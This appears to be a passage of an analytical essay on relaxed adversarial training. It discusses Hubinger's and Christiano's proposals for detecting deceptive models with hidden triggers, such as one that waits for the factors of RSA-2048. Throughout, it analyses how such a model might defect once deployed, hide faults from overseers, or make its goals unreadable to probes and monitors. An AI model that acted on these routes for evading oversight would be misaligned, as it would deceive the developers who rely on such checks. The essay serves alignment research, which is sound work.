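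With unlimited computing power, whether a defence is possible depends essentially on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers). The paper shows that with realistic computing power, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker could deliberately hide some triggers so well that no efficient method would find them. Ordinary training may never produce triggers that well hidden.

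For M, the learning defence would mean training a second model on M's answers to ordinary queries and comparing the two models' answers during deployment. This could work even if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, because nothing in the second model's training would teach it to treat them as special. But the theorem assumes a trigger chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would choose one that suited its purpose. The two models could also disagree for harmless reasons, since the second model, trained only on ordinary queries, may answer unusual ones incorrectly. The developers would have to compare the two models on every query whose answer could do irreversible harm, and have a safe response ready in case of disagreement.

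## Relaxed adversarial training on descriptions of inputs

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can attack M by describing a query, without producing the query itself. This description is called a pseudo-input. The developers consider how M would behave on a query that fits the description, and they train M to make a bad answer less likely.

A description may be true of many queries, one, or none. "The query contains the factors of RSA-2048" is true of every query that includes those two numbers. Relaxing the task still lets the adversary use any query it could have used before, because it can submit a complete query with the description "the query is exactly this text".

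### Attacks that no real input could carry out

The idea fits Christiano's view of verification, in which a proof of safety also has to rule out some attacks that no real input could carry out. Which of these attacks the adversary can use depends on the kind of proof. If the developers argue in formal logic from axioms, the adversary can use any imaginary world in which the axioms hold. If they use sum-of-squares proofs, which establish inequalities between polynomials, the adversary can use a "pseudodistribution", a set of numbers that meets some of the conditions a real probability distribution would meet. Allowing such attacks can make a system fail verification even if it is safe on every real input.

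Pseudo-inputs extend this approach to queries in ordinary language and replace the formal proof with the amplified overseer's judgement. Christiano accepts that passing such a test would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the traditional sense. If M passed, that would roughly mean the overseer could not think of a permitted description on which it expected M to fail.

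### Which descriptions the adversary may use

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes two requirements from Christiano. It must still be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input. And if a model behaves unacceptably on some of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These requirements conflict, because permitting more pseudo-inputs makes it easier for the adversary to catch a bad model but also makes a good model more likely to fail on one.

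Christiano would permit "an input that contains X", where X can be any content the adversary chooses. This description specifies part of the query but not how M responds to it. A model with the RSA trigger fails when X is the two factors. A good model can pass for every X, because it has no goal that X could trigger and honest mistakes count as acceptable behaviour.

He would not permit a description such as "an input that would make M want to kill everyone", because it specifies M's reaction in advance. An overseer that has to suppose such an input exists can only conclude that M would want to kill everyone. It would have to conclude the same about the best-behaved model imaginable, even if no real input could have that effect. Every model would fail no matter how it was changed, so the overseer's verdict would give no signal for improving M.

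The description "a query that contains a forged message from the developers announcing the end of training" is clearly about content, but many descriptions are harder to classify. For example, "a query that contains an argument M would find convincing for disobeying its developers" also mentions content, but picks it out by its effect on M. The developers could ban every description that refers to M's reactions, but an adversary could get around this by asking for "the most persuasive argument for disobedience that anyone could write". Hubinger doubts that such a restriction would be natural to implement once developers want to allow very general descriptions.

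### The yes-or-no penalty

Hubinger starts by writing Christiano's version as a formula, using these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The set of all inputs that M could receive, including any question |
| A | The set of all outputs, which he calls actions |
| M: X → A | The model, which gives an action for each input |
| 𝓜 | The set of all possible models |
| Amp: 𝓜 → 𝓜 | Amplification, which turns a model into a stronger one |
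| X_pseudo | The set of permitted pseudo-inputs |
| α | A single pseudo-input; α(x) is true if the input *x* fits the description |

The adversary and the checker are both the amplified overseer, answering different questions. With the questions slightly reworded, they are

Adv(M) = Amp(M)("On which pseudo-input is M especially likely to act unacceptably?")

C(M, α) = Amp(M)("Does M act unacceptably on α?")

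Adv(M) is a description from the set X_pseudo. One reader asked how this could be right, since Amp(M) produces actions. Hubinger replied that actions here are just pieces of text, so the developers can read one as a description. The checker C gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. M's penalty is the checker's verdict on the adversary's best suggestion:

L_M = C(M, Adv(M))

If M has the RSA trigger and the overseer sees it, the adversary outputs "a query that contains the factors of RSA-2048", the checker outputs "yes", and the penalty is 1. If M is a good model, the checker outputs "no" even for the adversary's best suggestion, and the penalty is 0.

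This penalty depends on a sensible choice of X_pseudo, since a single description of the forbidden kind would give every model a penalty of 1. It also treats all failures alike. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros gets the same penalty as one that misbehaves once the year is 2030, although the first will probably never misbehave and the second will do so within a few years. The penalty also doesn't reward partial improvement. If training lowers M's chance of misbehaving from 0.9 to 0.6, an overseer that may answer only yes or no will probably keep answering yes.

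### Weighting a failure by its probability

Hubinger therefore replaces the verdict with two probabilities. Writing α for the adversary's suggestion Adv(M), the new penalty is

L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ~ deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

The vertical bar means "given that", and x ~ deploy means that *x* is an input M receives in deployment. P_M is the amplified overseer in another role, answering questions of the form "What is the probability of A, given B?" The checker C now applies to a real input *x*, not to a description. The penalty is the chance that the description comes true in deployment, multiplied by the chance that M acts unacceptably if it does.

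Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that M will receive the factors of RSA-2048 at some point in its deployment, and a 0.9 chance that M will then act unacceptably. (Both numbers are invented.) The penalty is

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

If training lowers M's chance of misbehaving to 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.18, so the penalty now rewards partial improvement. If training removes the trigger and the chance drops to 0.01, the penalty is 0.003. The model that misbehaves only on text with an all-zero hash gets a penalty close to zero, because such text will almost certainly never appear. The overseer only has to judge how likely a triggering input is to appear, so the adversary no longer has to prove that one exists, which could have required settling an open mathematical conjecture.

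In this calculation, *x* stands for everything M receives over its whole deployment. If *x* were instead a single query chosen at random, and only one of a billion queries contained the factors, the penalty would be 0.9 in a billion, which would barely affect training next to the ordinary imitation loss. A trigger that appears once can still cause a catastrophe, so developers would need either to define *x* as the whole deployment's input or to give the penalty an enormous weight.

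*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* offers an alternative for a fixed set of deployment inputs, X_deploy:

L_M = P_M(∃x ∈ X_deploy, α(x)) · P_M(∃x ∈ X_deploy, α(x) → C(M, x))

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and the arrow means "if … then". This version is flawed if the arrow has its usual meaning in logic, where an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A routine request for a transit review does not contain the factors, so it makes the statement true whatever M does with it. For good and bad models alike, the probability on the right is then practically 1 and the penalty is 0.3. The conditional probability in the main formula avoids this because it covers only cases in which the factors arrive.

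What M would do with the factors is not a matter of chance if M always gives the same answer to the same query. It follows from M's parameters and some arithmetic, and probabilities are not in general well defined for logical questions like that. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer for a price instead. It considers a contract that pays $1 if the factors arrive and M acts unacceptably, with a full refund if the factors never arrive. At the break-even price *c*, the expected payment plus the expected refund equals the cost:

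c = 0.27 × $1 + 0.7 × c, so c = $0.90

The price matches the conditional probability of 0.9, and the overseer can name it without deciding what a probability of a mathematical fact means.

### Why the penalty never exceeds the total risk

Let F stand for the event that M acts unacceptably at some point in deployment, and α for the event that the description comes true. By the definition of conditional probability, the penalty is the probability that both happen:

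P(α) · P(F | α) = P(α and F)

M can also fail when the description does not come true, so the total risk is

P(F) = P(α and F) + P(not α and F)

Because the last term cannot be negative, the penalty never exceeds the total risk, whichever description the adversary picks. Suppose M also has a 0.1 chance of acting unacceptably in a deployment where the factors never arrive. The total risk is then 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the RSA description accounts for 0.27 of it.

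We can use these numbers to compare the penalties for different descriptions with the penalties for a well-behaved model whose risk is 0.001 whether or not the factors arrive.

| Description of what arrives in deployment | M with the trigger | Well-behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| Something containing the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 |
| Something that makes the model act unacceptably | 0.34 × 1 = 0.34 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 |
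| Anything at all | 1 × 0.34 = 0.34 | 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 |

The description in the middle row is the kind that Christiano had to forbid, but it does no harm under the new penalty. A good model still fails by definition on such an input, but the overseer thinks one is very unlikely to arrive, so the penalty stays small. Hubinger therefore thinks developers would no longer have to restrict X_pseudo so carefully.

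A description that is true of every input also gives exactly the total risk, but it contains no information about M, so the overseer has to estimate that risk without help. Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the probability estimates. The overseer has to discover any relevant information about M that the description doesn't contain.

Hubinger presents the largest penalty over all permitted descriptions as an approximation of the total risk. The penalty for a description α equals the total risk when P(not α and F) is zero, which means that α covers every failure that has any chance of occurring, though it may cover harmless inputs as well. In a footnote, Hubinger says the approximation is exact if and only if some description is true of exactly the inputs on which M acts unacceptably. A commenter correctly replied that such a description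 is enough but not necessary, since a description that is true of everything also works.

The commenter's condition was that the description with the largest penalty must be true wherever M acts unacceptably. This is correct except for failures that have no chance of occurring, which a description can omit without changing the result.

Because the penalty is a lower bound, a high value is more informative than a low one. If the probabilities are accurate, a penalty of 0.27 means the total risk is at least 0.27. A penalty of 0.0001 could mean M is safe, or that the adversary chose a poor description. Suppose M has 10,000 independent triggers, each with a 0.0001 chance of arriving, and always misbehaves when one does. No description of a single trigger gives a penalty above 0.0001, but the total risk is about 63%. To detect that risk, the adversary needs a description that covers many triggers,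 such as "a query which shows that somebody has done a computation the developers could not do". An adversary that could submit only complete queries would have to find the triggers one at a time.

The bound also holds only for true probabilities, or for estimates that are consistent with one another. An overseer that badly overestimates the chance of the factors arriving can penalize M by more than its real risk. Whether the overseer could know these probabilities depends mainly on what it can see inside M, though it may also be possible to calculate them numerically.

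### What an adversary still adds

If the description "anything at all" gives the exact risk, developers could drop the adversary and ask Amp(M) how likely M is to act unacceptably in deployment. Hubinger considers this and gives two reasons for keeping the adversary.

First, the adversary adds information to the process. The developers tell the overseer that looking for a specific weakness is a good way to judge M, and they show it what a useful answer looks like by choosing X_pseudo. They can require descriptions that are easy to check. The question "What would M do with the factors of RSA-2048?" directs the overseer to the part of M that multiplies numbers and to whatever uses the result, whereas "What is the chance that M ever fails?" is a vague question about every situation M might meet. Hubinger grants that an overseer might break the general question into specific ones without being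 told to.

A specific description can also correct an estimate that is too optimistic. Suppose the overseer, asked directly, puts the total risk at 0.01, but then gives the RSA description probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. Their product, 0.27, is only part of the total risk, so it can't be larger than the total. The developers then know that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, even if they don't know the true risk. This is probably the most useful practical consequence of the lower bound, because it lets them check the overseer without needing a real failure.

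Hubinger's other reason is that developers can train the adversary. They could reward it for descriptions on which the overseer thinks M likely to fail, which gives it more to learn from than imitating an amplified system does. He proposes rewarding it for a high value of P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy). If that were the only reward, the adversary could exploit it with the description "an input that makes M act unacceptably", which scores 1 for any model and from which the developers learn nothing. They would have to exclude such descriptions after all, or reward the whole product. That description also gets the highest possible score under the product, so they would also need to reward descriptions that make the overseer's job easier.

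A trained adversary could be a separate system from the overseer, but then the developers have to make sure that it behaves acceptably too. Hubinger suggests giving it such a narrow task that its data are not rich enough for it to learn complex deception. His example is a theorem prover that looks for proofs of the form

α → ∃x ∈ X, C(M, x)

The prover chooses an assumption α and proves that, if α is true, some input makes M act unacceptably. Its reward is the probability the overseer gives to α. For the RSA trigger, the prover would show from M's parameters how M responds to the correct factors, and the overseer would only need to judge how likely α is. But proving what a large network does is extremely difficult, and the prover would need a precise definition of C. A proof that an input exists also doesn't show that anyone will send it to M, so α would have to cover that.

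### Adding the penalty to amplification

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger adds relaxed adversarial training to five of the eleven proposals. The simplest of these is "imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training", in which M learns to imitate Amp(M) and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) assesses it. With λ for the weight that the developers give to the penalty, the combined loss can be written as

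L_total = L_imitation + λ · L_M

One round of training with the probability penalty would go like this:

1. Amp(M) answers a batch of ordinary training queries, and the developers measure how far M's answers differ from these.
2. Amp(M) describes a kind of input on which M seems likely to act unacceptably.
3. Amp(M) estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely M is to act unacceptably if it arrives.
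4. The developers adjust M's parameters to lower the combined loss.
5. They build a new Amp(M) from the improved model and repeat the process.

The penalty can differ between two models that have the same imitation loss. With λ = 1 and the RSA description, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the model with the trigger and 0.0003 to that of the well-behaved model. Training now favors the well-behaved model, although neither model has ever received a query containing the factors.

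Lowering the penalty is harder than lowering the loss on a real query. When developers have a query, they can run M on it and calculate how each parameter affected the answer. When they have only a description, they get just the overseer's estimate for M as a whole. They could ask the overseer to evaluate several slightly different versions of M and adjust M towards those with lower estimates, but this would be slow because each estimate may take many calls to M. They could also train a fast network to predict the overseer's estimates and use its gradients to adjust M, but M might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

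Hubinger compares this proposal with intermittent oversight, in which Amp(M) inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the developers update the model that M is imitating. The overseer's verdict does not enter the loss. M could become deceptive between inspections, and the overseer would then have to detect deception that M was trying to hide. A penalty applied throughout training could steer M away from deception before it starts. Hubinger again suggests that the overseer could enforce myopia for this purpose.

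Training M on the penalty carries a greater risk than intermittent oversight does that M learns only to appear acceptable. Hubinger warns that M's internals could become so hard to understand that it passes inspection without meeting the condition. Intermittent oversight puts less pressure on M to do this, because developers do not train M on the verdict. Developers who use the penalty could also leave some inspections out of the loss, so that M is not trained on those verdicts.

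The penalty could also take much more of the overseer's time than occasional inspections, but because it trains M to pass inspections, it may save the developers from repeatedly building models that fail. Hubinger thinks which approach takes less work depends on whether the penalty makes models more or less transparent.

He expects no difference between the two proposals in the limit of unlimited data and perfect imitation, where M would match the vast tree of people consulting one another with or without the penalty. But this holds only if some model imitates the tree perfectly and an amplified overseer can tell that it is not catastrophic. If every perfect imitator is too complicated for the overseer to make that judgment, the imitation loss and the penalty conflict, and developers have to give up some of M's ability or accept a model that the overseer doubts.

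A variant of the proposal replaces imitation with approval, so that M learns to give answers Amp(M) rates highly. Developers could then combine approval and oversight in a single score. Hubinger worries that training on approval directly rewards M for fooling the person in Amp(M), which could make M more likely to hide facts during oversight. But he also thinks that training copies of M to be helpful might make Amp(M) a better overseer. Imitation seems the safer starting point for a search for hidden goals, because at least the main part of the loss does not reward persuasion.

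### Whether describing a trigger is harder than recognising it

One commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argued that the adversary still has a harder task than M, because proposing a solution is usually harder than checking one, as with proofs. The adversary has to come up with a situation in which M would misbehave, while M only has to recognise that situation when it arrives. M may not even encode in advance that it would misbehave there.

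For the RSA trigger, this is a strong objection to ordinary adversarial training but a weak one to the relaxed kind, because the adversary only has to find M's check for the factors, not the factors themselves. In general, if M has planned when to misbehave, it has already thought of the situation, and an adversary that can read M's internals can find the description there. The commenter reached a similar view after talking to Hubinger, with one exception.

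The exception is a model that has not planned anything yet. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment, meaning that the model appears aligned only because of a defect or gap in its reasoning. With more information or more time to think, it might become deceptive. Suppose M has never considered that its transit reviews give it influence over what gets built. A query asking for a thirty-year strategy might lead it to realize this. M contains no trigger for the adversary to read, so the adversary has to work out where M's reasoning would lead. After deployment, other AI systems might deliberately look for such situations.

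The amplified overseer can think for longer than M does, so it could follow M's reasoning further and report where it goes wrong. But doing so may also lead the copies of M in the overseer to the dangerous conclusion, and they would then be helping to oversee M while pursuing the goal the developers were trying to prevent.

The commenter also asked whether suboptimality alignment covers every case in which M has not thought of the situation beforehand. The agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors seems to be a counterexample. It fails in a maze with blue doors without having planned to, and more thinking time would not change its objective. But such cases should be easier for the adversary to find. If the adversary can read the objective "reach something red", it can describe mazes whose doors are not red, even though the agent has never represented such a maze. The objection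 is therefore most serious for models whose goals would change as they reasoned.

### When training on a description changes the forecast

Another objection is that the words "in deployment" make the overseer's task circular. The overseer has to predict what the finished model will encounter and do, but that model depends on what the developers train it on, which depends on the overseer's prediction. A commenter worried that there might be no stable solution.

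Suppose the overseer proposes a description only if it expects the description to pose a risk above 0.05 in the finished model. If it leaves out the RSA description, M will keep its trigger and the risk will be 0.27, which is above the threshold. If it proposes the description, training will lower the risk to 0.003, which is below the threshold. Either way, its forecast is wrong. An overseer that proposed the description at random 82% of the time would be consistent, because the average risk would be about 0.05, but M would keep its trigger in the other 18% of cases.

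The commenter suggested several solutions. The most straightforward is to ask what would happen if the developers stopped training and deployed M now. The overseer then judges the current model and does not have to predict the effect of its own advice. The RSA description scores 0.27, the developers train on it, its score falls to 0.003, and the adversary proposes something else. If later training brings the trigger back, the score rises and the adversary proposes the description again. The overseer must reason about a deployment that won't happen, but that seems easier than predicting the result of training that it helps direct.

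The developers could also count everything after the present moment as deployment, including the rest of training, which the commenter thought might amount to the same thing. They could also examine the proposed descriptions. If the overseer keeps predicting strange and alarming situations after deployment, that is a warning sign about the finished model. According to the commenter, Hubinger preferred to avoid pseudo-inputs and inspect M directly for a property such as myopia. This removes the need to forecast deployment, but it relies even more on being able to interpret M's internals.

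The chance that a description comes true depends on M, even when the current model is the one being judged. A deployed model affects what people do and therefore what they send it. If M had the goal of obtaining the factors of RSA-2048, it could recommend research that would make factoring easier, or ask users to run parts of the computation. The 0.3 in the example would have to be the probability in a world with this particular M in it, and it might be much lower for a model without that goal.

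## What the overseer must be able to see inside the model

When the adversary offers only a description of a trigger, the overseer cannot test M by running it on a query. It has to use M's parameters and activations (the numbers a network computes in its internal layers while processing an input) to estimate what M would do with the factors of RSA-2048. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* splits the difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is that the overseer, Amp(M), contains copies of M, so if M behaves unacceptably, Amp(M) may do so too. The oversight problem is that even an entirely trustworthy Amp(M) would still have to detect the fault in M and guide training to remove it.

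### Overseeing with an earlier copy

Hubinger first responds to the recursion problem by pointing out that the method only has to work for the models that training would actually pass through. A fully deceptive M might corrupt any overseer built from it, but this does no harm if training never produces such an M. He also thinks that including humans in the overseer, at least in the early rounds, will probably be critical to keeping Amp(M) more aligned and more capable than M.

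Developers could then build the overseer, Amp(M_i), from M_i, a trusted copy of M saved after training step *i*. Let *r* be the smallest number of further steps after which M could convince Amp(M_i) that it is acceptable when it isn't. M may become unacceptable well before then, as long as the overseer can still notice. At step *i* + *r* − 1, Amp(M_i) searches back through the saved copies for the first unacceptable one, and the developers retrain from the copy before it.

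Suppose the developers trust M_100, believe that *r* is 16, and stop at step 115 with 15 new copies to check. Suppose also that the fault entered at step 111. The overseer starts in the middle and halves the range each time. It finds M_108 acceptable, M_112 unacceptable, M_110 acceptable and M_111 unacceptable. After these four inspections, the developers know to go back to M_110. They also have to change the training, since repeating the same step on the same data would probably produce the same fault.

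Now suppose the fault entered at step 109, and the developers were wrong about *r* because M can hide the fault from step 112 onwards. The overseer correctly finds M_108 acceptable. It then inspects M_112, M_114 and M_115, which all look acceptable, so it reports no fault. M_115 becomes the next trusted copy, and the next overseer inherits the fault. If the overseer had inspected all 15 copies, it would have caught the fault in M_109, M_110 and M_111. Since nobody knows how to measure *r* for a real model, the eleven extra inspections seem worthwhile.

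Developers could also oversee more often, which leaves M less time to learn to hide a fault. But every handover to a new trusted copy risks approving a faulty one. If that risk were 1% for each handover, independent of the others, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 handovers would be about 63%. Longer intervals mean fewer handovers, but the overseer then falls further behind M in ability.

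### Four conditions for reliable oversight

Setting recursion aside, Hubinger lists the conditions that must hold for a trustworthy overseer to do its job. Let ε be the largest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate, say one in a thousand.

1. When the overseer puts the chance below ε, the true chance is below ε.
2. When the true chance is above ε, some description of an input would convince the overseer of this.
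3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model for which the overseer is confident that the chance is below ε.

The first condition requires the overseer to have a clear standard of acceptable behaviour and accurate probabilities. The overseer has to know something about deployment to judge how likely a description is to come true. Hubinger notes that this may be a drawback, because a model that better understands how deployment differs from training can choose better when to misbehave. But the overseer can be uncertain about most descriptions, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep every estimate high regardless of the evidence.

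Caution helps with the second and third conditions. Suppose the overseer assigns a 0.2 chance of acting unacceptably to any model it cannot read. A bad model then passes only if it lowers that estimate to 0.001. The adversary can point to a part of M that the overseer cannot read and describe a failure that this part might cause, without having to prove that M is bad.

The fourth condition is the hardest because the same caution applies to good models. The estimate has to fall from 0.2 to 0.001 for a good M too, and a good M may cooperate and still have internals that nobody can follow. It also has to be competitive, which means performing about as well as a model trained without this requirement and costing little more to produce. Training might find many good, competitive models, none of which the overseer could verify. This would not be dangerous in itself, since the overseer would reject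 every model, but the developers would then have to choose between having no usable model and relaxing their standard.

Hubinger therefore considers transparency the core problem and distinguishes three ways to get it. Developers can inspect M with transparency tools after training, reward it during training for being easy to read, or choose an architecture that is easier to read. He expects them to need some combination of these. The overseer would want to know which facts M relies on, which factors affect its decisions most, what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what objective it is pursuing, if any.

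In one of his sketches, the architecture gives M separate parts for its picture of the world, its search for plans and its objective. The overseer checks that nothing has leaked between them. It then only has to confirm that the objective is the intended one and that the other parts do not favour any particular values. Shah doubted that this plan was practical, because he guessed that many ways to be intelligent do not divide into these parts.

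Hubinger's other sketch drops the objective and trains a model only to predict. One commenter questioned whether a good enough predictor could avoid searching for plans. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, it might have to work out whether the company's engineers could have solved a technical problem, and it might do that by searching for a solution itself.

### Whether the overseer knows what the model knows

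The overseer cannot check its estimates for the RSA trigger against any examples, but Hubinger argues that they could still be good. If M doesn't represent some feature of its input, or cannot test for it, that feature shouldn't affect whether M misbehaves. The overseer therefore only has to consider features that M represents and can test for. Amp(M) is a stronger version of M, so it should represent all of those features too.

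However, a network can know things that its answers don't reveal. M could multiply two numbers and compare the product with RSA-2048 without being able to report that it does this, just as people can recognise a face but not explain how. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted pictures look good. If an action would tamper with the cameras, the model may in some sense know this, but the predicted pictures don't show it.

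In the earlier *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything that a model knows, a property he calls "ascription universality". Developers find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but M might lie or have no way of answering, so the definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to M. For example, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite, then in some sense the program knows that the number is prime. By the same reasoning, an M that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 knows whether they are in its input.

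The definition then compares the two sets of beliefs from the developers' point of view. Write 𝔼 for what the developers expect, 𝔼¹ for what the overseer expects, and 𝔼² for the expectations ascribed to M. The overseer "epistemically dominates" M if, for every quantity X and every simple enough piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The overseer dominates M if the developers would always adopt the overseer's answer, whatever else they learned about M's beliefs. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that M would act unacceptably on receiving the factors at 0.02, and someone then finds a way of reading M's planning that implies a chance of 0.9. The overseer dominates M only if the developers would stay at 0.02 rather than move towards 0.9, trusting the overseer to have already taken into account whatever M knows.

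This would be a strong defence against trickery. In Christiano's example, a system designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could use to take control. If the weakness would work, a dominating overseer would know about it too. But the standard is subjective, so developers who understand M poorly could trust an overseer that M can fool. Christiano accepts this because people worry about AI safety when they have reasons to expect harm, and his condition would remove those reasons. A process that selects among many systems may also find one that happens to fool the overseer, so he applies the condition to the whole process, including the selection. For M, that process is its training.

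In practice, he suggests combining amplification with tools that show what M is thinking and relate its behaviour to its training data. But he doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would be universal without further ideas. Hubinger's requirement is somewhat weaker, since the overseer only has to be better informed than M on questions that bear on oversight. But most of these questions are about M's internals, so Amp(M) would have to know more about M than M knows about itself.

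Christiano is most worried about reasoning that works well but is too alien for the overseer to interpret. He imagines a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The program picks the table that maximises a particular mathematical quantity while satisfying certain constraints, then reads its forecast from a single entry. If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain accurate information about the world, but the rows are unlabelled, so the overseer would have to discover which fact each one stands for. Christiano hopes that this would not be much harder than finding the program, but calls his argument for it speculative.

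Hubinger raises a different difficulty in *nuances with ascription universality*. If a deceptive system were replaced with a table of the answers it would have given to every question, the table would give the same deceptive answers without doing any reasoning, so an overseer looking for deceptive thoughts would find none. No real model is a complete table, but Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something similar, because a powerful system that trains another can leave the results of its reasoning in the new model without the reasoning itself. Distillation produces M in every round, so the overseer would have to examine the systems that produced M's training answers as well as M. Saved copies and training records would help, but developers would also need to understand how training produced each part of the model.

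Suboptimality alignment remains a problem too, because an overseer that knows everything M knows now may not know what M will conclude later.

### Looking for the fault in ordinary training runs

Christiano argues that malign failures rely on machinery that M already uses in training. If so, the overseer could study M on ordinary training queries, where it can run M as often as it likes, and would not need to analyse M's response to every conceivable input.

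In the comments, the reader who had doubted verification objected that this seemed to assume M would not generalise well beyond its training data. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this, and that M might behave very intelligently on unfamiliar queries. He claimed that the intelligent parts of M must also do something on familiar queries, because performing well in training is the only thing that makes them intelligent. The reader accepted this and said they had misread a sentence in the essay as meaning that M could not act intelligently outside its training data.

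The argument is convincing about skills. An M that sabotages a transit design needs to understand transit design, which it learned by answering ordinary queries. The argument is weaker about what directs those skills, because the part that decides when to switch to the hidden goal can be very small. Suppose M reasons on every query about whether training has ended. The overseer then has millions of ordinary runs in which to find that reasoning. But M could instead answer well by default unless something looks very unusual. Then the overseer might see only a part that detects unusual inputs, which a harmless model would also have.

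A commenter on a related essay by Christiano raised a similar objection. If a deceptive model devoted only about 1% of its thinking to whether it should turn on its developers, it could hide this in so many ways that the overseer would need a complete understanding of the model to find it. The commenter doubted that anything like current transparency techniques could provide that understanding. Christiano has said elsewhere in these discussions that the overseer needs to learn what facts M knows, which is a smaller task than understanding everything M does. But M knows the fact "these two numbers multiply to RSA-2048" only when the factors are present, and they never are during training. Christiano calls the whole argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

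Experiments on sleeper agents do not settle the question, because researchers deliberately trained those models on examples that contained the trigger, so the computation behind the harmful behaviour ran during training. A real test would need a model that had become able to misbehave competently under a condition it never met in training. Researchers could then check whether records of its ordinary runs contained any warning signs.

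### Training the model to satisfy the overseer

If the overseer can read M's internals, developers will be tempted to include its verdict in the loss, which brings back the objection that M may learn only to look acceptable. The gradient depends only on the verdict, so removing a hidden goal and making it unreadable get the same reward if they lower the overseer's estimate by the same amount. If making the goal unreadable is easier, training will tend to do that.

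Hubinger replied that the signal only has to work until M becomes deceptive, and that the danger before then is ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training signal. Myopia suits this plan because a model would have to lose it before becoming deceptive. If the overseer detects the first signs of concern for the future and training removes them, M never starts trying to hide anything.

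In a later discussion he went further, saying that developers have already lost if someone can hand them any model at all and ask whether it is deceptive. Another participant thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, since developers could train an overseer specifically to detect deception and it might become very good at it. He agreed that monitoring the model throughout training would make detection much safer.

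Hubinger rightly replies that a model is easier to oversee when it isn't trying to deceive. But even before M becomes deceptive, overfitting could hide its goals from the overseer. Suppose M starts to care slightly about the future, in a form the overseer can read. Training penalises that form. If a less readable form performs just as well, gradient descent may drift towards it, even though nothing in M is trying to hide. M could then become deceptive without the overseer noticing. Whether this happens in practice is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study with probes.

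### Evidence from probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict some property of what the network is doing, such as whether its answer is dishonest. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe predicts that the property is present.

Probes can find information that a model's answers don't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question about whether something was valid, and so was right exactly half the time. Its internals still separated the valid cases from the invalid ones fairly well. So did the gap between the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" just before answering, which ranked the cases by validity with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 would be guessing. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the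 best probe separated the cases better than the output scores did, but with 4 billion parameters there was no difference. Developers could therefore learn a good deal from M's output scores before trying anything more elaborate. However, the model in this experiment was biased towards "yes" and had no reason to hide anything, so a deceptive M's output scores might reveal less.

Even an accurate probe can mislead the overseer about why M acts as it does. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. For example, a probe might show that M can tell tests from real queries, but many harmless models can probably do that too. The overseer needs to know whether M changes its behaviour as a result, so it has to intervene in M and see what changes.

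The evidence is less encouraging for reading hidden goals than for reading single facts or properties. In the auditing games, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent did best with tools that wrote varied inputs. The method that gave a planted objective the top rank needed text in which the model was already pursuing that objective, which an overseer working only from a description doesn't have.

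More is known about what happens when developers train against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the most direct test. The researchers used probes as the only signal for improving behaviour. They tried to make two models less harmful, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse, and to make Qwen3-14B more honest. To train the harmfulness probes, they used 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. They then had the model write new answers and penalised it for each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the probe's score *z*, where a positive score means that the probe detects the unwanted property:

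penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 receives a penalty of 3, and a token with a score of −1 or lower receives no penalty. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

The result depended on whether the probe changed during training. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the model quickly shifted its activations to the safe side of the probe's threshold and remained harmful. When they updated the probe after every change to the model, harmful answers fell substantially and honesty improved, with little loss of general ability. A new probe trained on the finished model detected the property about as well as a probe on the original model, so training had not made the property unreadable, which was the possibility raised in the objection.

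The fixed-probe result is a clear case of the overfitting Hubinger expects. These models weren't trying to deceive anyone, but training against a fixed judge still made that judge useless. The result is also in tension with his answer to recursion, which relies on an overseer that stays the same while M changes. The trusted copy might avoid the problem by refreshing its tools. The researchers updated their probes by running the same labelled answers through the latest version of the model each time, and the trusted copy could do this without containing any part of the new M.

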